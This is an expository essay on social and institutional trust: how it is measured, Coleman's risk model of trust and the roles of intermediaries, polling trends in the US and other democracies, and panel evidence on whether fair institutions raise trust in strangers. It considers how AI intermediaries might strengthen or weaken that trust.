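# Can AI intermediaries rebuild trust in other people and in institutions, or will they erode it further?

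## Trust, trustworthiness and the role of an intermediary

To trust someone is to depend on them while knowing that they could let you down. Social scientists study two broad kinds of trust. Generalized trust, also called social trust, is the belief that most people, including strangers, are trustworthy. Institutional trust is the expectation that bodies such as governments, courts, the police or the press will act competently and fairly. Both kinds matter because people constantly deal with others whom they cannot check, as when they pay a seller they have never met or take a vaccine on the word of a health agency.

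Many of those dealings now pass through AI. An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between a person and another person, an institution or a body of information. Examples include a chatbot on a tax office's website, a general assistant that someone asks about an election, a program that drafts a landlord's reply to a tenant, and a model that scores sellers in an online marketplace. An AI system that tidies someone's private spreadsheet is not an intermediary, because nobody is on the other side. Companion chatbots are an edge case because they don't connect their users to anyone, but they still matter for trust if time with them replaces time with people.

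### Measuring trust

Most of what researchers know about generalized trust comes from one survey question. Interviewers ask people whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or one can't be too careful. Lin and Gelfand (2025), in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, trace the question to the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who used it in 1948. The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, adopted it in 1981. According to *Trust Games and Beyond* (2019), the American General Social Survey's version was adapted from an older "misanthropy index".

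The phrase "most people" is the survey question's weak point, because one respondent may picture the neighbours and another the whole country. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, call this the radius problem, and it makes comparisons between countries unreliable. Lin and Gelfand's objection is more basic. They argue that the question measures only a default faith in the character of strangers, which they think is a Western way of trusting. In more collectivist societies people protect themselves through close, committed relationships, so someone who would lend money to any cousin but to no stranger is counted as distrustful. Lin and Gelfand report that, across five international datasets, trust scores rise with a country's cultural similarity to the United States. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because the scores also rise with the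 quality of a country's institutions, and strangers may be safer to trust where the courts work.

To measure institutional trust, interviewers read out a list of named bodies. In an American series that the sociologist James Coleman used, they asked whether respondents had a great deal of confidence, some, or only a little in the people running nine institutions, among them Congress, major companies, medicine and the press. Such lists mix representative institutions (parliaments, governments and political parties) with implementing institutions (the civil service, the legal system and the police), which carry out law and policy. The two groups behave differently, and citizens are most likely to encounter an official chatbot when dealing with implementing institutions. Asking about the people running an institution also ties the answer to its leaders, so a respondent who despises a minister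 but thinks well of the ministry's staff can give only one answer.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), objected to polls of this sort altogether, arguing that sensible people asked whether they trust fishmongers or teachers would reply, "To do what?" O'Neill might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Some pollsters do name a task. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites in the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, against 18% for journalists. Even then, the answers are about a whole profession, while people have to decide whether to trust a particular doctor or article.

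Experimenters try to measure trust by watching what people do with money instead of asking their opinions. In the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, two anonymous players start with $10 each. The first may send any part of it to the second, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second then decides how much to send back. Suppose the first player sends $5. The second receives $15 and now holds $25. If the second returns $7, the players finish with $12 and $18, so both gain. If the second returns nothing, they finish with $5 and $25. A purely selfish second player would always keep the money, so a first player who expects selfishness sends nothing.

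According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players in the original experiment sent something, and the average amount was $5.16. On average, senders got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 second players who received more than a token transfer, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

The sum sent is only a partial measure of trust. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated an older test in which the second player cannot send anything back. First players sent less in that version than in the ordinary game, which suggests that they send part of the money out of trust and the rest out of concern for the other player. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large representative samples in six OECD countries, found that the returns people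 expected explained only a small part of how much they sent. In *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, Ashraf and colleagues (2006) suggest that some senders send money for the warm glow of being kind. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) pooled 162 versions of the game with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent also depended on whether the experimenters paid out at random and whether the partner was simulated.

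Still, the measures are somewhat informative. *Measures of interpersonal trust*, an OECD working paper, reports a significant correlation between survey answers and experimental behaviour at the country level. A larger limitation for studying intermediaries is that Berg and colleagues deliberately excluded reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, which third parties usually supply. They did this so that only trust could explain why participants sent money.

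### Trust as a bet

Coleman put third parties at the centre. In a paper from 1981/82, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, and again in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), Coleman treated trust as a decision under risk. Someone who places trust hands over money, time or control before knowing what the other party will do with it. Three quantities matter: the probability *p* that the other party proves trustworthy, the gain *G* if so, and the loss *L* if not. A rational person who neither likes nor dislikes risk should place trust when

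*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as saying that *p* must exceed *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain is 5 and the loss is 10, trust is worth placing only when the probability *p* exceeds 10/15, or two thirds. At a probability of 0.7, the expected gain of 3.5 exceeds the expected loss of 3, but at 0.6 the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 4. The first player in the trust game who sends $5 hoping to get $7 back risks $5 to gain $2, and so needs a probability above five sevenths.

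The condition also reveals a flaw in the survey question. Two people can both put *p* at 0.7 for strangers and still act differently because one has more to lose. If *L* rises from 10 to 20, the threshold rises to 0.8, which is above their *p*. A poor respondent who answers that one can't be too careful may be reporting how much they could lose rather than how trustworthy they think strangers are.

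The formula does not fully describe what people do, as the trust game experiments show. It is used here to identify what an intermediary can change.

### Advisers, guarantors and entrepreneurs

Coleman takes one example from a book on merchant banking. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London bank Hambros because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release a repaired ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost at least £20,000. The Hambros manager telexed a bank in Amsterdam, and within three minutes, with nothing signed, that bank had told the yard that the money was at its disposal. The Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, and Hambros trusted the shipowner.

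Coleman says that anyone who makes a business of this needs a lot of information about the people to be trusted and a high standing with the people doing the trusting. He then distinguishes three roles, each of which closely matches a term of the formula, though he did not make that link himself.

An adviser changes the trustor's estimate of *p*. In Coleman's example, a farmer's hay baler broke with rain on the way. A neighbour fetched a second farmer, who did not know the first but took the neighbour's word and baled the field for the price of the fuel. A chatbot plays the neighbour's part when someone asks it whether a roofing firm is sound. How far the estimate should move depends on how well the adviser distinguishes honest firms from dishonest ones. Suppose *p* starts at 0.6, below the two-thirds threshold. If the adviser approves 90% of honest firms and 10% of dishonest ones, its approval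 raises *p* to about 0.93. If it approves every firm, *p* should stay at 0.6, and a customer who treats its approval as informative will hire the firm and lose 1 on average.

A guarantor reduces *L*, the trustor's potential loss. Hambros owed the Amsterdam bank the £200,000 whatever the shipowner did. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 10, a guarantor who refunds 8 of the 10 leaves the trustor risking 2, and the threshold for *p* drops from two thirds to two sevenths. At a *p* of 0.6, the trustor now expects to gain 2.2 but the guarantor expects to lose 3.2, so together they expect to lose 1, as the trustor would have alone. A guarantor survives only by charging for the service, recovering money from cheats, or picking trustees better than its customers could. An AI example would be a marketplace system that vets sellers and automatically refunds buyers whose goods never arrive. The software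 has no money of its own, so the value of the guarantee depends on the company's willingness to pay.

Entrepreneurs mainly increase *G*. They pool resources from many trustors and place them where they can produce something that no single contributor could. Coleman's political examples are Sam Rayburn and Lyndon Johnson, who as congressional leaders collected votes from members with little interest in a bill and repaid them with favours later. An AI agent could similarly pool ten thousand households' electricity contracts and bargain with suppliers for all of them at once. If pooling doubles the gain from 5 to 10, the threshold for *p* falls from two thirds to one half. But *p* now depends on the agent's choices as well as on the supplier's honesty.

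An intermediary who acts as an adviser loses credibility when wrong, while one who acts as a guarantor loses money. When an AI gives the advice, its developer's credibility is at stake, but the developer may not find out that the advice was wrong.

The tax office's chatbot fits Coleman's scheme badly because it belongs to the trustee. His nearest equivalent is the Washington lobbyist who introduces interested parties to officials and depends on the officials' trust in the lobbyist's judgment. Unlike a lobbyist, who can refuse an embarrassing client, the chatbot cannot refuse the tax office, its only client. Its assurances about the office are therefore weak evidence, however well it explains the forms.

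### Why more trust is not always better

The discussion so far concerns what the trustor believes, but O'Neill's argument depends on separating this from whether the other party deserves trust. Trust is a response, and to place it well people have to judge trustworthiness by asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill therefore calls more trust a stupid aim, since people can trust too much, as did the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Too little trust also does harm, as when parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

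Trust is warranted when it matches how trustworthy its object is. In Coleman's terms, a person's estimate of *p*, the probability that the other party is trustworthy, is close to the true value. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 10, someone who believes *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.5 will place trust and lose 2.5 on average. Someone who believes *p* is 0.6 when it is really 0.9 will refuse and miss an average gain of 3.5. An intermediary that makes everyone more trusting helps the second person and hurts the first.

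O'Neill also rejects the task of "rebuilding" trust, because trust is something other people give. All an institution can do is be trustworthy and offer usable evidence that it is. One of O'Neill's examples is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The refund reduces the customer's loss, and it is also evidence about *p*, because a bad shop could not afford to offer it.

*The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) tests whether raising trust is enough to improve cooperation. The 629 participants, mostly students in Zurich, played employers and workers in small markets over repeated rounds. Before the start, some employers saw results from a past session in which workers had repaid high wages with effort, and others saw a session in which they had not. The first group began with more trust. This gained them nothing where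 employers could break their wage promises and nobody could recognize a past partner. Employers kept their promises in only 13% of deals in the high-trust markets and 11% in the low-trust ones, and workers' effort averaged 2.6 and 2.5 on a nine-point scale. When wages became binding, extra trust helped for a while, but the benefit faded as employers learned that generous wages were not profitable on average. When employers could also track each worker's record, the benefit was large and lasted until the final rounds.

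Better enforcement, in turn, did little for employers who began with low trust. So an AI intermediary that only reassures people should have little lasting effect, while one that supplies track records could achieve much more, provided people start out willing to trust. However, the participants were students playing for modest sums, and no AI was involved.

Coleman described another way trust can stop reflecting trustworthiness. In the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, professors rarely dealt with students directly and relied on one another's opinions. One professor would praise a student, a second would repeat the praise, and the first would take it as confirmation. The student's reputation rose sharply until somebody looked at the actual work. People who consult the same AI model risk a similar error. When they compare notes and agree, their agreement will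 look like independent evidence, even though it came from a single source.

Better evidence does not help if nobody can use it. In the lecture on audit, O'Neill points out that public trust fell during decades of stricter accountability, and partly blames reports and ratings that laypeople cannot assess. A machine that could turn such material into an honest account of what someone can be trusted to do would be worth having. In the 2013 talk, however, O'Neill finds little evidence in the polls that trust has declined across the board.

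## Where trust has fallen and the explanations offered

Polls taken since O'Neill's talk support the doubt that trust has declined generally. Trust in elected institutions has fallen in much of the democratic world, but trust in the police has risen, as has trust in strangers in several rich countries. The United States does not fit this pattern well, and because so much of the research is American, it is easy to mistake a decline there for a general one.

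### Parliaments lose trust while the police gain it

In the broadest study, political scientists pooled 3,377 surveys that 50 research projects carried out in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. The surveys had 5.3 million respondents but differed in wording and answer options, so the researchers reduced every answer to trusting or not trusting. They then estimated trends in trust for six institutions. Their regional and global estimates used only the 89 countries that had been democracies for most of the period.

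Trust in representative institutions fell between 1990 and 2019. By the simplest of the three methods, the share of people who trust their parliament fell by about 8 percentage points, and the share who trust their government by about 7. Trust in the police rose by more than 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the legal system had no clear worldwide trend. Another method gives a fall of 18 points for parliaments, from 52.5% to 34.5%, so the decline is much more certain than its size. Within a single country, trust in parliament, government and parties rises and falls almost together, but trust in the police hardly moves with them.

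Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including Argentina, Australia, Brazil, France, Italy, South Korea, Spain and the United States. It rose in only six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The trend for implementing institutions, such as courts and police, also has exceptions. Trust in courts fell in Bulgaria, Croatia and several of their neighbours, and trust in both courts and police fell in Moldova and Ukraine. Trust in parliament also rose in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and, since 2000, Russia, none of which is a democracy. Those parliaments probably did not become more trustworthy, and some respondents may have thought it unwise to criticize them to an interviewer.

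For years many scholars denied that trust was declining. The political scientist Pippa Norris argued in 2011 that trust in political institutions rises and falls without a lasting direction, a pattern that Norris and others called "trendless fluctuations". Studies of Western Europe from the 1980s to the 2010s reached a similar conclusion and found the sharpest drop in the years of the financial crisis. Russell Dalton, who concentrated on the United States and Canada, found decline there and in almost every other rich democracy. The two camps disagreed partly because they looked at different institutions, countries and decades.

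The pooled surveys partly support Norris, since most countries show trendless fluctuation. But among countries with a trend, falls in trust are six times as common as rises. Whether this is a crisis depends on what people have stopped trusting. Support for democracy as an ideal has stayed high, and satisfaction with how democracy works has not fallen steadily, so the distrust seems to concern elected politicians. That is only mildly reassuring, because citizens who trust the police but not parliament may tolerate a leader who uses the police to sideline parliament. The data end in 2019, before the pandemic.

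Official chatbots mostly speak for implementing institutions, which have kept the public's trust in most democracies. A bad chatbot could therefore damage trust in them more than a good one could rebuild it.

### The United States

Americans' trust in their national government has fallen for most of the past 60 years. In polls compiled by the Pew Research Center (2025), the share who trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time was 73% in 1958, 77% in 1964, 36% at the end of 1974 and 17% in September 2025.

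The polling company Gallup asks about each branch of the federal government separately. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows for trust in all three branches and in the government's handling of both domestic and international problems. Trust was 33% for the executive, 28% for the legislature and 46% for the judiciary, according to *Trust In the Executive Branch Hits Lowest Level Ever* (International Business Times, 2026). The executive's previous low was 40%, recorded in 1974, after Watergate, and again in 2024. Trust in the government's handling of international problems fell 12 points in a year and trust in its handling of domestic problems fell 5, leaving both at about 33%.

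Trust in American courts has fallen, while courts elsewhere have mostly kept theirs. In polls, trust in the judiciary first dropped below 50% in September 2022, about three months after the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion (Lotz 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*). Among Democrats, trust in the judicial branch fell from 58% in 2020 to 23% in 2026. Ratings of most executive departments are also down, with Defense, State and Justice at new lows (Jones 2026, *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year*).

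Yet Americans like much of what their government runs. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) found that they viewed eight of 12 agencies more favourably than unfavourably, with the National Park Service, the National Weather Service and the Postal Service especially popular. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reported that 67% trusted their local government and 55% their state government in Gallup's September 2026 poll. Agencies that deliver mail or forecasts seem to fare better than departments closely tied to the president. An AI system that helps someone book a campsite therefore starts from a much better position than one that explains a Justice Department decision.

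### What the partisan reversal says about the measure

In 2026, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust information from federal agencies, the reverse of 2024. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked 1,036 adults how much they trusted this information. The share of Republicans who trusted it at least a moderate amount had risen from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats had fallen from 72% to 41%. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in between. Both changes are too large to be explained by the margin of error, which is 4.1 points overall and wider for each party.

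Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* describes how this came about. The table gives the average share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust, with separate figures for supporters of the president's party and of the opposing party.

| Trust in | President's party, 1970s | President's party, 2020s | Opposing party, 1970s | Opposing party, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
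| The executive branch | 75% | 87% | 49% | 7% |
| Handling of international problems | 82% | 76% | 64% | 20% |
| Handling of domestic problems | 70% | 71% | 54% | 18% |

In the 1970s about half of the president's opponents still trusted the executive branch. Now almost none do, and when a party loses the White House, its supporters stop trusting it at once. Republicans' trust in the executive branch rose by 83 points in the year to September 2025. No organization that size becomes so much more trustworthy in a year, so many respondents must be judging mainly the president rather than the institution.

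Partisan loyalty explains only part of the change. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) reports that after Trump's return, the administration cut the number of government statisticians and altered long-standing health advice. A Democrat who trusts federal figures less for that reason is responding to evidence. About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike place little or no trust in federal advice on vaccination. A change in party control also cannot explain the drop in trust between 2025 and 2026, because the same president was in office throughout. In a Fox News poll that The Daily Beast reported, the share of Republicans who do not trust the government rose from 48% to 63% in a year.

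People who disapprove of their leaders can trust institutions more than those who approve. *U.S. Trust in Elections Diverges From Global Pattern* (Vigers and Ray, 2026) reports that Americans who disapprove of the national leadership are the most confident that elections are honest, a pattern Gallup has found nowhere else.

All this makes it hard to measure how an AI service affects trust. If a federal agency launched a chatbot in 2024 and surveyed its users in 2026, Republican users would report more trust than before and Democratic users less, but the chatbot may have caused neither change. A usable test must compare people who used the service with similar people who didn't, at the same time and under the same government.

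### Trust in strangers

Generalized trust in the United States fell and then leveled off. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of adults who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew's own 2023-24 poll found 34% again, and other versions of the question also show trust flat or rising slightly since 2018.

Trust in strangers has often risen elsewhere. It rose by around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to World Values Survey figures cited by Silver and colleagues. The European Social Survey, which uses a scale from 0 to 10, also shows many European publics becoming more trusting. The United States stood near the middle of 14 rich countries in 2020, below Denmark and Sweden and above France and Italy. In Canada and the United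 Kingdom, trust in government fell while trust in strangers rose, so the two need not move together across a whole country, whatever the connection between them. Panel studies that follow the same people are the best evidence on that connection.

Americans' trust in one another as voters has fallen more steadily than their trust in Washington. Scribner reports that 51% trust the American people to make judgments under the democratic system, down from 86% in 1976. Democrats, Republicans and independents are within four points of one another, so this measure does not show the partisan reversal that distorts measures of trust in Washington.

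A falling national average may also hide many individual changes in trust. Pew asked more than 4,000 people the question in March 2020, about a week after the pandemic was declared, and again in February 2025. A quarter changed their answer, with 14% gaining trust and 11% losing it. Some of those changes are surely noise, since a person torn between two answers may choose differently on another day. Still, people who said they did not live comfortably were more likely than others to lose trust, even after adjusting for other demographic differences. If adults do revise their view of strangers, experience with an AI intermediary might also change it, for better or worse.

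### Explanations and their limits

Researchers have proposed many causes for the fall in trust, and nearly all of the evidence is correlational. Besides the internet, eight explanations come up repeatedly. Some concern trust in governments, some concern trust in strangers, and a few could apply to both.

One explanation for falling trust is bad government and hard times, and the timing often fits. Trust in Washington fell from 53% in 1972 to 36% by the end of 1974, the years of Watergate, and trust in parliaments fell sharply in southern Europe after the 2008 financial crash. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that Americans' average confidence in national institutions has been below 30% for five straight years, starting in 2022, when inflation was high. The record lows of 2026 also coincided with lower ratings of government performance. *Fewer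 say US federal government improves their lives, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 43% of adults thought the federal government effective at improving people's lives, down from 51% in 2025. But economic slumps cannot fully explain the decline, because trust in the police kept rising through the 2008 crash, and trust in political parties did not drop sharply then, having already fallen steeply in the 1990s. Partisanship can also affect both trust and judgments of performance, so the two may fall together because people dislike the president.

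Corruption is a more direct reason for distrust, since a corrupt official is by definition untrustworthy. Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026) reports that the 89% figure is 10 points higher than the previous year's and well above the 72% to 79% that Gallup found from 2010 to 2025. Democrats account for most of the jump, going from 76% to 91%, so the belief that government is corrupt partly reflects the same partisan mood. Corruption looks even weaker as a general explanation when other rich countries are included. Gallup figures quoted in Mediaite's *Whopping 9 in 10 Americans Believe There’s ‘Widespread Corruption’ Within US Government* show that the median share of people in OECD countries who see widespread corruption fell from 69% in 2009 to below 60% since 2022, but parliaments in many of those countries did not regain trust as a result.

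People may also distrust governments that do not listen. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, surveys what drives trust in public institutions. In its 2023 wave, which covered 30 countries, 69% of people who felt they had a say in what their government does trusted it, against 22% of those who felt they had none. But the survey compares different people at one moment, and someone who already likes the government will tend to feel heard by it. Still, unlike the others, this explanation roughly fits the pattern in the pooled surveys. Parliaments and parties promise people a say and the police do not, so frustration at having no say should reduce trust in parliaments and parties but not in the police. The explanation also suggests that a chatbot which answers questions quickly but passes nothing back to decision-makers would not address the complaint.

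Inequality is offered mainly as an explanation for distrust of strangers. Silver and colleagues point out that the American middle class's share of household income has fallen in nearly every decade since 1970, and that people who think the system favours the powerful may come to see others as selfish. Trust also rises with income, from about one in five adults in households below $30,000 a year to half in those above $150,000. This gap supports the inequality explanation less than it seems to, because poorer people might trust less even in an equal but poor society, since a loss hurts them more. If hardship is the cause, a refund guarantee could help a poor buyer without any change in the distribution of income. The evidence does not separate hardship from inequality, although people short of money lost trust more often in the re-interviews, which fits hardship at least as well as inequality.

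Polarization is most convincing as an explanation for the fall in trust in the federal government. Since the 1970s, average trust across Gallup's five federal measures has dropped 35 points among opponents of the president's party and only 6 among its supporters. But it has also dropped 26 points among independents. They may dislike both parties, in which case hostility between the parties has reduced trust in government even among people who belong to neither. Polarization is a much weaker explanation for the decline in trust in strangers. Silver and colleagues suggest that political hostility encourages an "us versus them" outlook, but trust in strangers has been flat since 2018, through some very bitter elections.

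Ethnic diversity is the most contested explanation. Studies in several countries, including one of Danish neighbourhoods, have linked it to lower trust in strangers. In a Pew survey of March 2025, more than two thirds of Americans who described their neighbours as similar to themselves in race, politics and education trusted most or all of them, while most of those who saw their neighbours as very different trusted only some or none. The direction of cause is unclear here, because mistrustful people may notice more differences.

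Growing diversity could also lower a national average without making anyone less trusting. About 40% of White Americans say most people can be trusted, compared with 21% of Black and 23% of Hispanic Americans. Suppose a country goes from 80% White to 60%, while trust stays at 40% among White residents and 22% among everyone else. The average falls from 36.4% to 32.8%. That 3.6-point drop would account for less than a third of the 12-point American decline, and it would leave the gap between groups unexplained. Silver and colleagues connect the gap to collective and personal experience of discrimination, so some of this distrust is well founded. Diversity does not have to reduce trust, since Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have grown more diverse and more trusting at the same time.

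The political scientist Robert Putnam blames the fall in trust on the loss of shared social life. In *Bowling Alone*, he argues that Americans used to meet people unlike themselves in churches and clubs and learned to trust them there. Time-use studies find Americans spending more time alone, and the share who trust all or most of their neighbours fell from 52% to 44% in a decade. People who often attend religious services are more trusting than people who don't, even after adjusting for demographics, but people who pray often or call religion important are no more trusting than others. This is what one would expect if meeting other people matters more for trust than religious belief does.

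Other findings fit Putnam's explanation less well. Atheists and agnostics are among the most trusting groups, at 45% each, and trusting people are only slightly more likely than others to attend community meetings. Americans also kept more to themselves after 2020, but trust in strangers did not fall further. Companion chatbots would lower trust in the way Putnam describes if they replaced human company, but the evidence that spending less time with others lowers trust is suggestive at best.

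Generational replacement explains how trust has declined better than it explains why. Each recent generation of Americans has been less trusting than the one before it at the same age, so the average falls as older people die. Only 26% of adults under 30 say most people can be trusted, against 44% of those 65 and over. By a rough calculation, this gap could account for the whole decline. If 7% of the adult population turns over every five years, and people who trust at a rate of 26% replace people who trust at 44%, the average falls by about 1.3 points every five years, almost exactly the pace of the decline from 1972 to 2018. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the gap may exist because people grow more trusting as they age.

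Younger generations kept replacing older ones after 2018, but trust stopped falling. This may be because, among people Pew interviewed twice, gains in trust outnumbered losses by three points over five years, which would more than cancel a 1.3-point loss from replacement. These findings do not identify what made younger Americans warier, but they do mean that a change in how people deal with strangers could take decades to show up fully in the polls, because its largest effect may be on those who grow up with it.

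## How treatment by institutions shapes trust in strangers

People may learn how far to trust strangers partly from how public officials treat them, as the political scientists Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle proposed in 2008. Under their institutional theory, citizens come to trust one another when the officials they meet are fair and honest rather than corrupt.

### How a clerk could change someone's view of strangers

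Suppose a woman applies for a building permit and the clerk hints at a bribe. *Social and Political Trust in a Low Trust Society* (Bargsted, Ortiz and colleagues, 2022) lists three mechanisms by which Rothstein and Stolle thought such treatment would affect trust in strangers. Through inference, the applicant reasons that if even officials cheat, other people probably do too. Through incentives, more people cheat because officials accept bribes and favours. Through consequences, cheats go unpunished, which makes cheating more common still. Inference changes the applicant's estimate of *p*, the probability that a stranger proves trustworthy, while the other two mechanisms change *p* itself.

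People may be mistaken when they infer from officials' behaviour how far to trust strangers. Holmberg and Rothstein (2020), in *Social Trust*, observe that people draw conclusions from what others do and from what they only think others do. A televised scandal could therefore lower trust in neighbours who have done nothing wrong. The inference also requires citizens to see the official as representative of the population, which is doubtful when the official is a chatbot. The other mechanisms depend on enforcement. According to *Law-breaking, fairness, and generalized trust*, people see less risk in trusting strangers when they expect the state to restrain cheats and settle disputes.

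Some researchers doubt that enforcement creates trust at all. *Enhancing feelings of security* (Spadaro, Gangl and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the crowding-out view. If the police catch every fraudulent seller, a buyer can rely on the police without considering the seller's character. This kind of confidence is assurance, and it should vanish wherever the police cannot reach. Heavy enforcement might even make people think that others need policing. In one set of trust games, rules that raised the cost of betrayal made players more willing to trust, but reduced the trust that did not depend on incentives. Defenders of institutions reply that assurance can lead to trust, since people who deal safely with many strangers may come to think well of strangers generally.

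The political scientist Eric Uslaner rejects the institutional theory more thoroughly. He argues that parents pass trust on to their children and that later experience changes it little. On this view, trusting people trust both officials and strangers, and a more honest permit office would not make anyone trust their neighbours more.

Immigrants provide evidence for both theories. Sønderskov and Dinesen, in *Danish Exceptionalism*, cite Uslaner's finding that immigrants' trust in the United States tends to reflect trust levels in their grandparents' country of origin. They also cite studies of immigrants in western Europe, which found that conditions in the new country markedly affected trust.

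### Following the same people over time

A survey taken at one moment cannot decide between the theories, because both predict that people who trust institutions will also trust strangers. Panel studies can do better. A simple model of panel data is

*S*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b* × *I*ᵢₜ + *w*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *S*ᵢₜ is person *i*'s trust in strangers in survey wave *t*, and *I*ᵢₜ is the same person's trust in institutions. The term *w*ₜ captures anything that moves everybody in that wave, such as a recession, and *e*ᵢₜ is whatever remains. The fixed term *a*ᵢ stands for everything about the person that stays the same, including genes, upbringing and lasting optimism. Subtracting one wave from the next gives

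change in *S* = *b* × (change in *I*) + change in *w* + change in *e*

and *a*ᵢ has disappeared, because it was the same in both waves. So if Uslaner is right that trust is a fixed trait, *b* should be about zero.

Suppose Anna scores 0.8 out of 1 on both kinds of trust and Ben scores 0.4 on both. Comparing them suggests that an extra point of institutional trust adds a point of trust in strangers. But if Anna's institutional trust later rises to 0.9 and her trust in strangers rises only to 0.82, then *b* is 0.2, and most of the gap between her and Ben came from their temperaments or childhoods.

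The fixed term does not remove the effects of things that change between waves, such as losing a job, which may make someone trust both the government and other people less. It also doesn't show which kind of trust changed first. To test this, researchers use a cross-lagged model, which asks whether institutional trust in one wave predicts trust in strangers in the next among people who started out equally trusting of strangers. They then run the same test in reverse.

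Researchers applied both methods to two Danish panels. One followed a random sample through interviews in 1990, 1999 and 2008. The other surveyed people again in 2011 and 2012 who had first answered between 2002 and 2009. The researchers measured institutional trust by averaging answers about parliament, the courts, the police and either the public sector or politicians.

In three of the four fixed-term models, people whose institutional trust rose also became more trusting of strangers, and the exception had the smallest sample. A fairly typical change in institutional trust, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, went with a 0.04 change in trust in strangers in the shorter panel and, in the longer one, a 6-point change in the probability of saying that most people can be trusted. In the cross-lagged models, institutional trust predicted later trust in strangers, while the reverse effect was weak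 or absent. These results call for caution because fewer than half of the original respondents stayed in either panel, and trusting people may be more willing to keep answering.

A later test on Dutch and Swiss panels supported the same conclusion as the Danish one. In the Dutch panel, the questions about institutions came some months before the questions about strangers, which slightly weakens the argument that trust in strangers came first. All three countries are rich, fairly equal and well governed, so their citizens may have unusually good reason to generalize from officials to everyone else.

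Chile is a harder test because only 13% of its people say that most others can be trusted. Bargsted and colleagues analysed yearly interviews with about 2,000 urban adults from 2016 to 2019, which covered trust in the government, political parties, Congress and the courts. In models with a fixed effect for each person, a rise of 0.1 in institutional trust was associated with a rise of 0.011 to 0.013 in trust in strangers in the same year, roughly half the effect in the shorter Danish panel. Replacing the government with the police barely changed the results.

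Unlike the European studies, the Chilean one also found that trust in strangers raised trust in institutions. That effect was about half as large as the effect in the other direction under strict assumptions and about equal under looser ones, although some of the looser models failed a statistical check. The Chilean effects appear mostly within a single survey wave, so the order of events is less clear than in Denmark. In all four countries, when a person's trust in institutions rises, their trust in strangers tends to rise too. Whether trust in strangers also raises trust in institutions remains open.

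The Chilean data also give Uslaner some support. When something pushed a person's trust in strangers above or below its usual level, it was back to normal by the next year, whereas a shock to institutional trust lasted longer. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (La Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer, 2025), a study of institutional trust, distinguishes "active updating", in which experience permanently moves a person's baseline, from "settled dispositions", in which people only drift around a baseline that formed early. Chileans' trust in strangers looks more like a settled disposition. Bargsted and colleagues read the same result as proof that trust is malleable. Both readings can be right, because an institution may keep trust in strangers up for as long as the institution itself is trusted, while one pleasant visit to a public office has little lasting effect.

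The panels measure trust in institutions rather than treatment by officials, so they do not test whether an honest clerk raises trust in the office. They also average together representative and implementing institutions. The institutional theory is mainly about officials who apply rules to individuals, so if it is right, trust in the police and the civil service should matter more than trust in parliament. That would help to explain how trust in strangers could rise in Canada and Britain while trust in government fell. But in the Danish panels, answers about all four bodies moved together so closely that the researchers could not separate them.

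### The rise of trust in Denmark

In 1979, 47% of Danes said most people can be trusted, about the same share as in the United States. By 2009, the Danish share had risen to 79%. Sønderskov and Dinesen argue that inherited culture cannot explain so large a change in thirty years, and examine several other causes.

A fall in inequality or ethnic diversity can't explain why trust rose in Denmark, because both increased over the same period. Diversity may even have slowed the rise, since trust suffered in Danish municipalities that became more diverse.

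Generational replacement is a better explanation for the rise in Danish trust. Danes born before 1930 were less trusting than those born later, the opposite of the American pattern, and their share of the population fell from 30% in 1980 to 10% in 2005. Part of the gap between generations reflects schooling. In a 2008 survey, the estimated probability of trusting most people was 58% for Danes with only primary education and 93% for those with a long university education, although studies of twins cast doubt on whether education itself is the cause. But replacement cannot explain most of the rise, because replacing a fifth of the population with people 30 points more trusting would raise the average by only 6 points, and trust rose almost in parallel in every generation.

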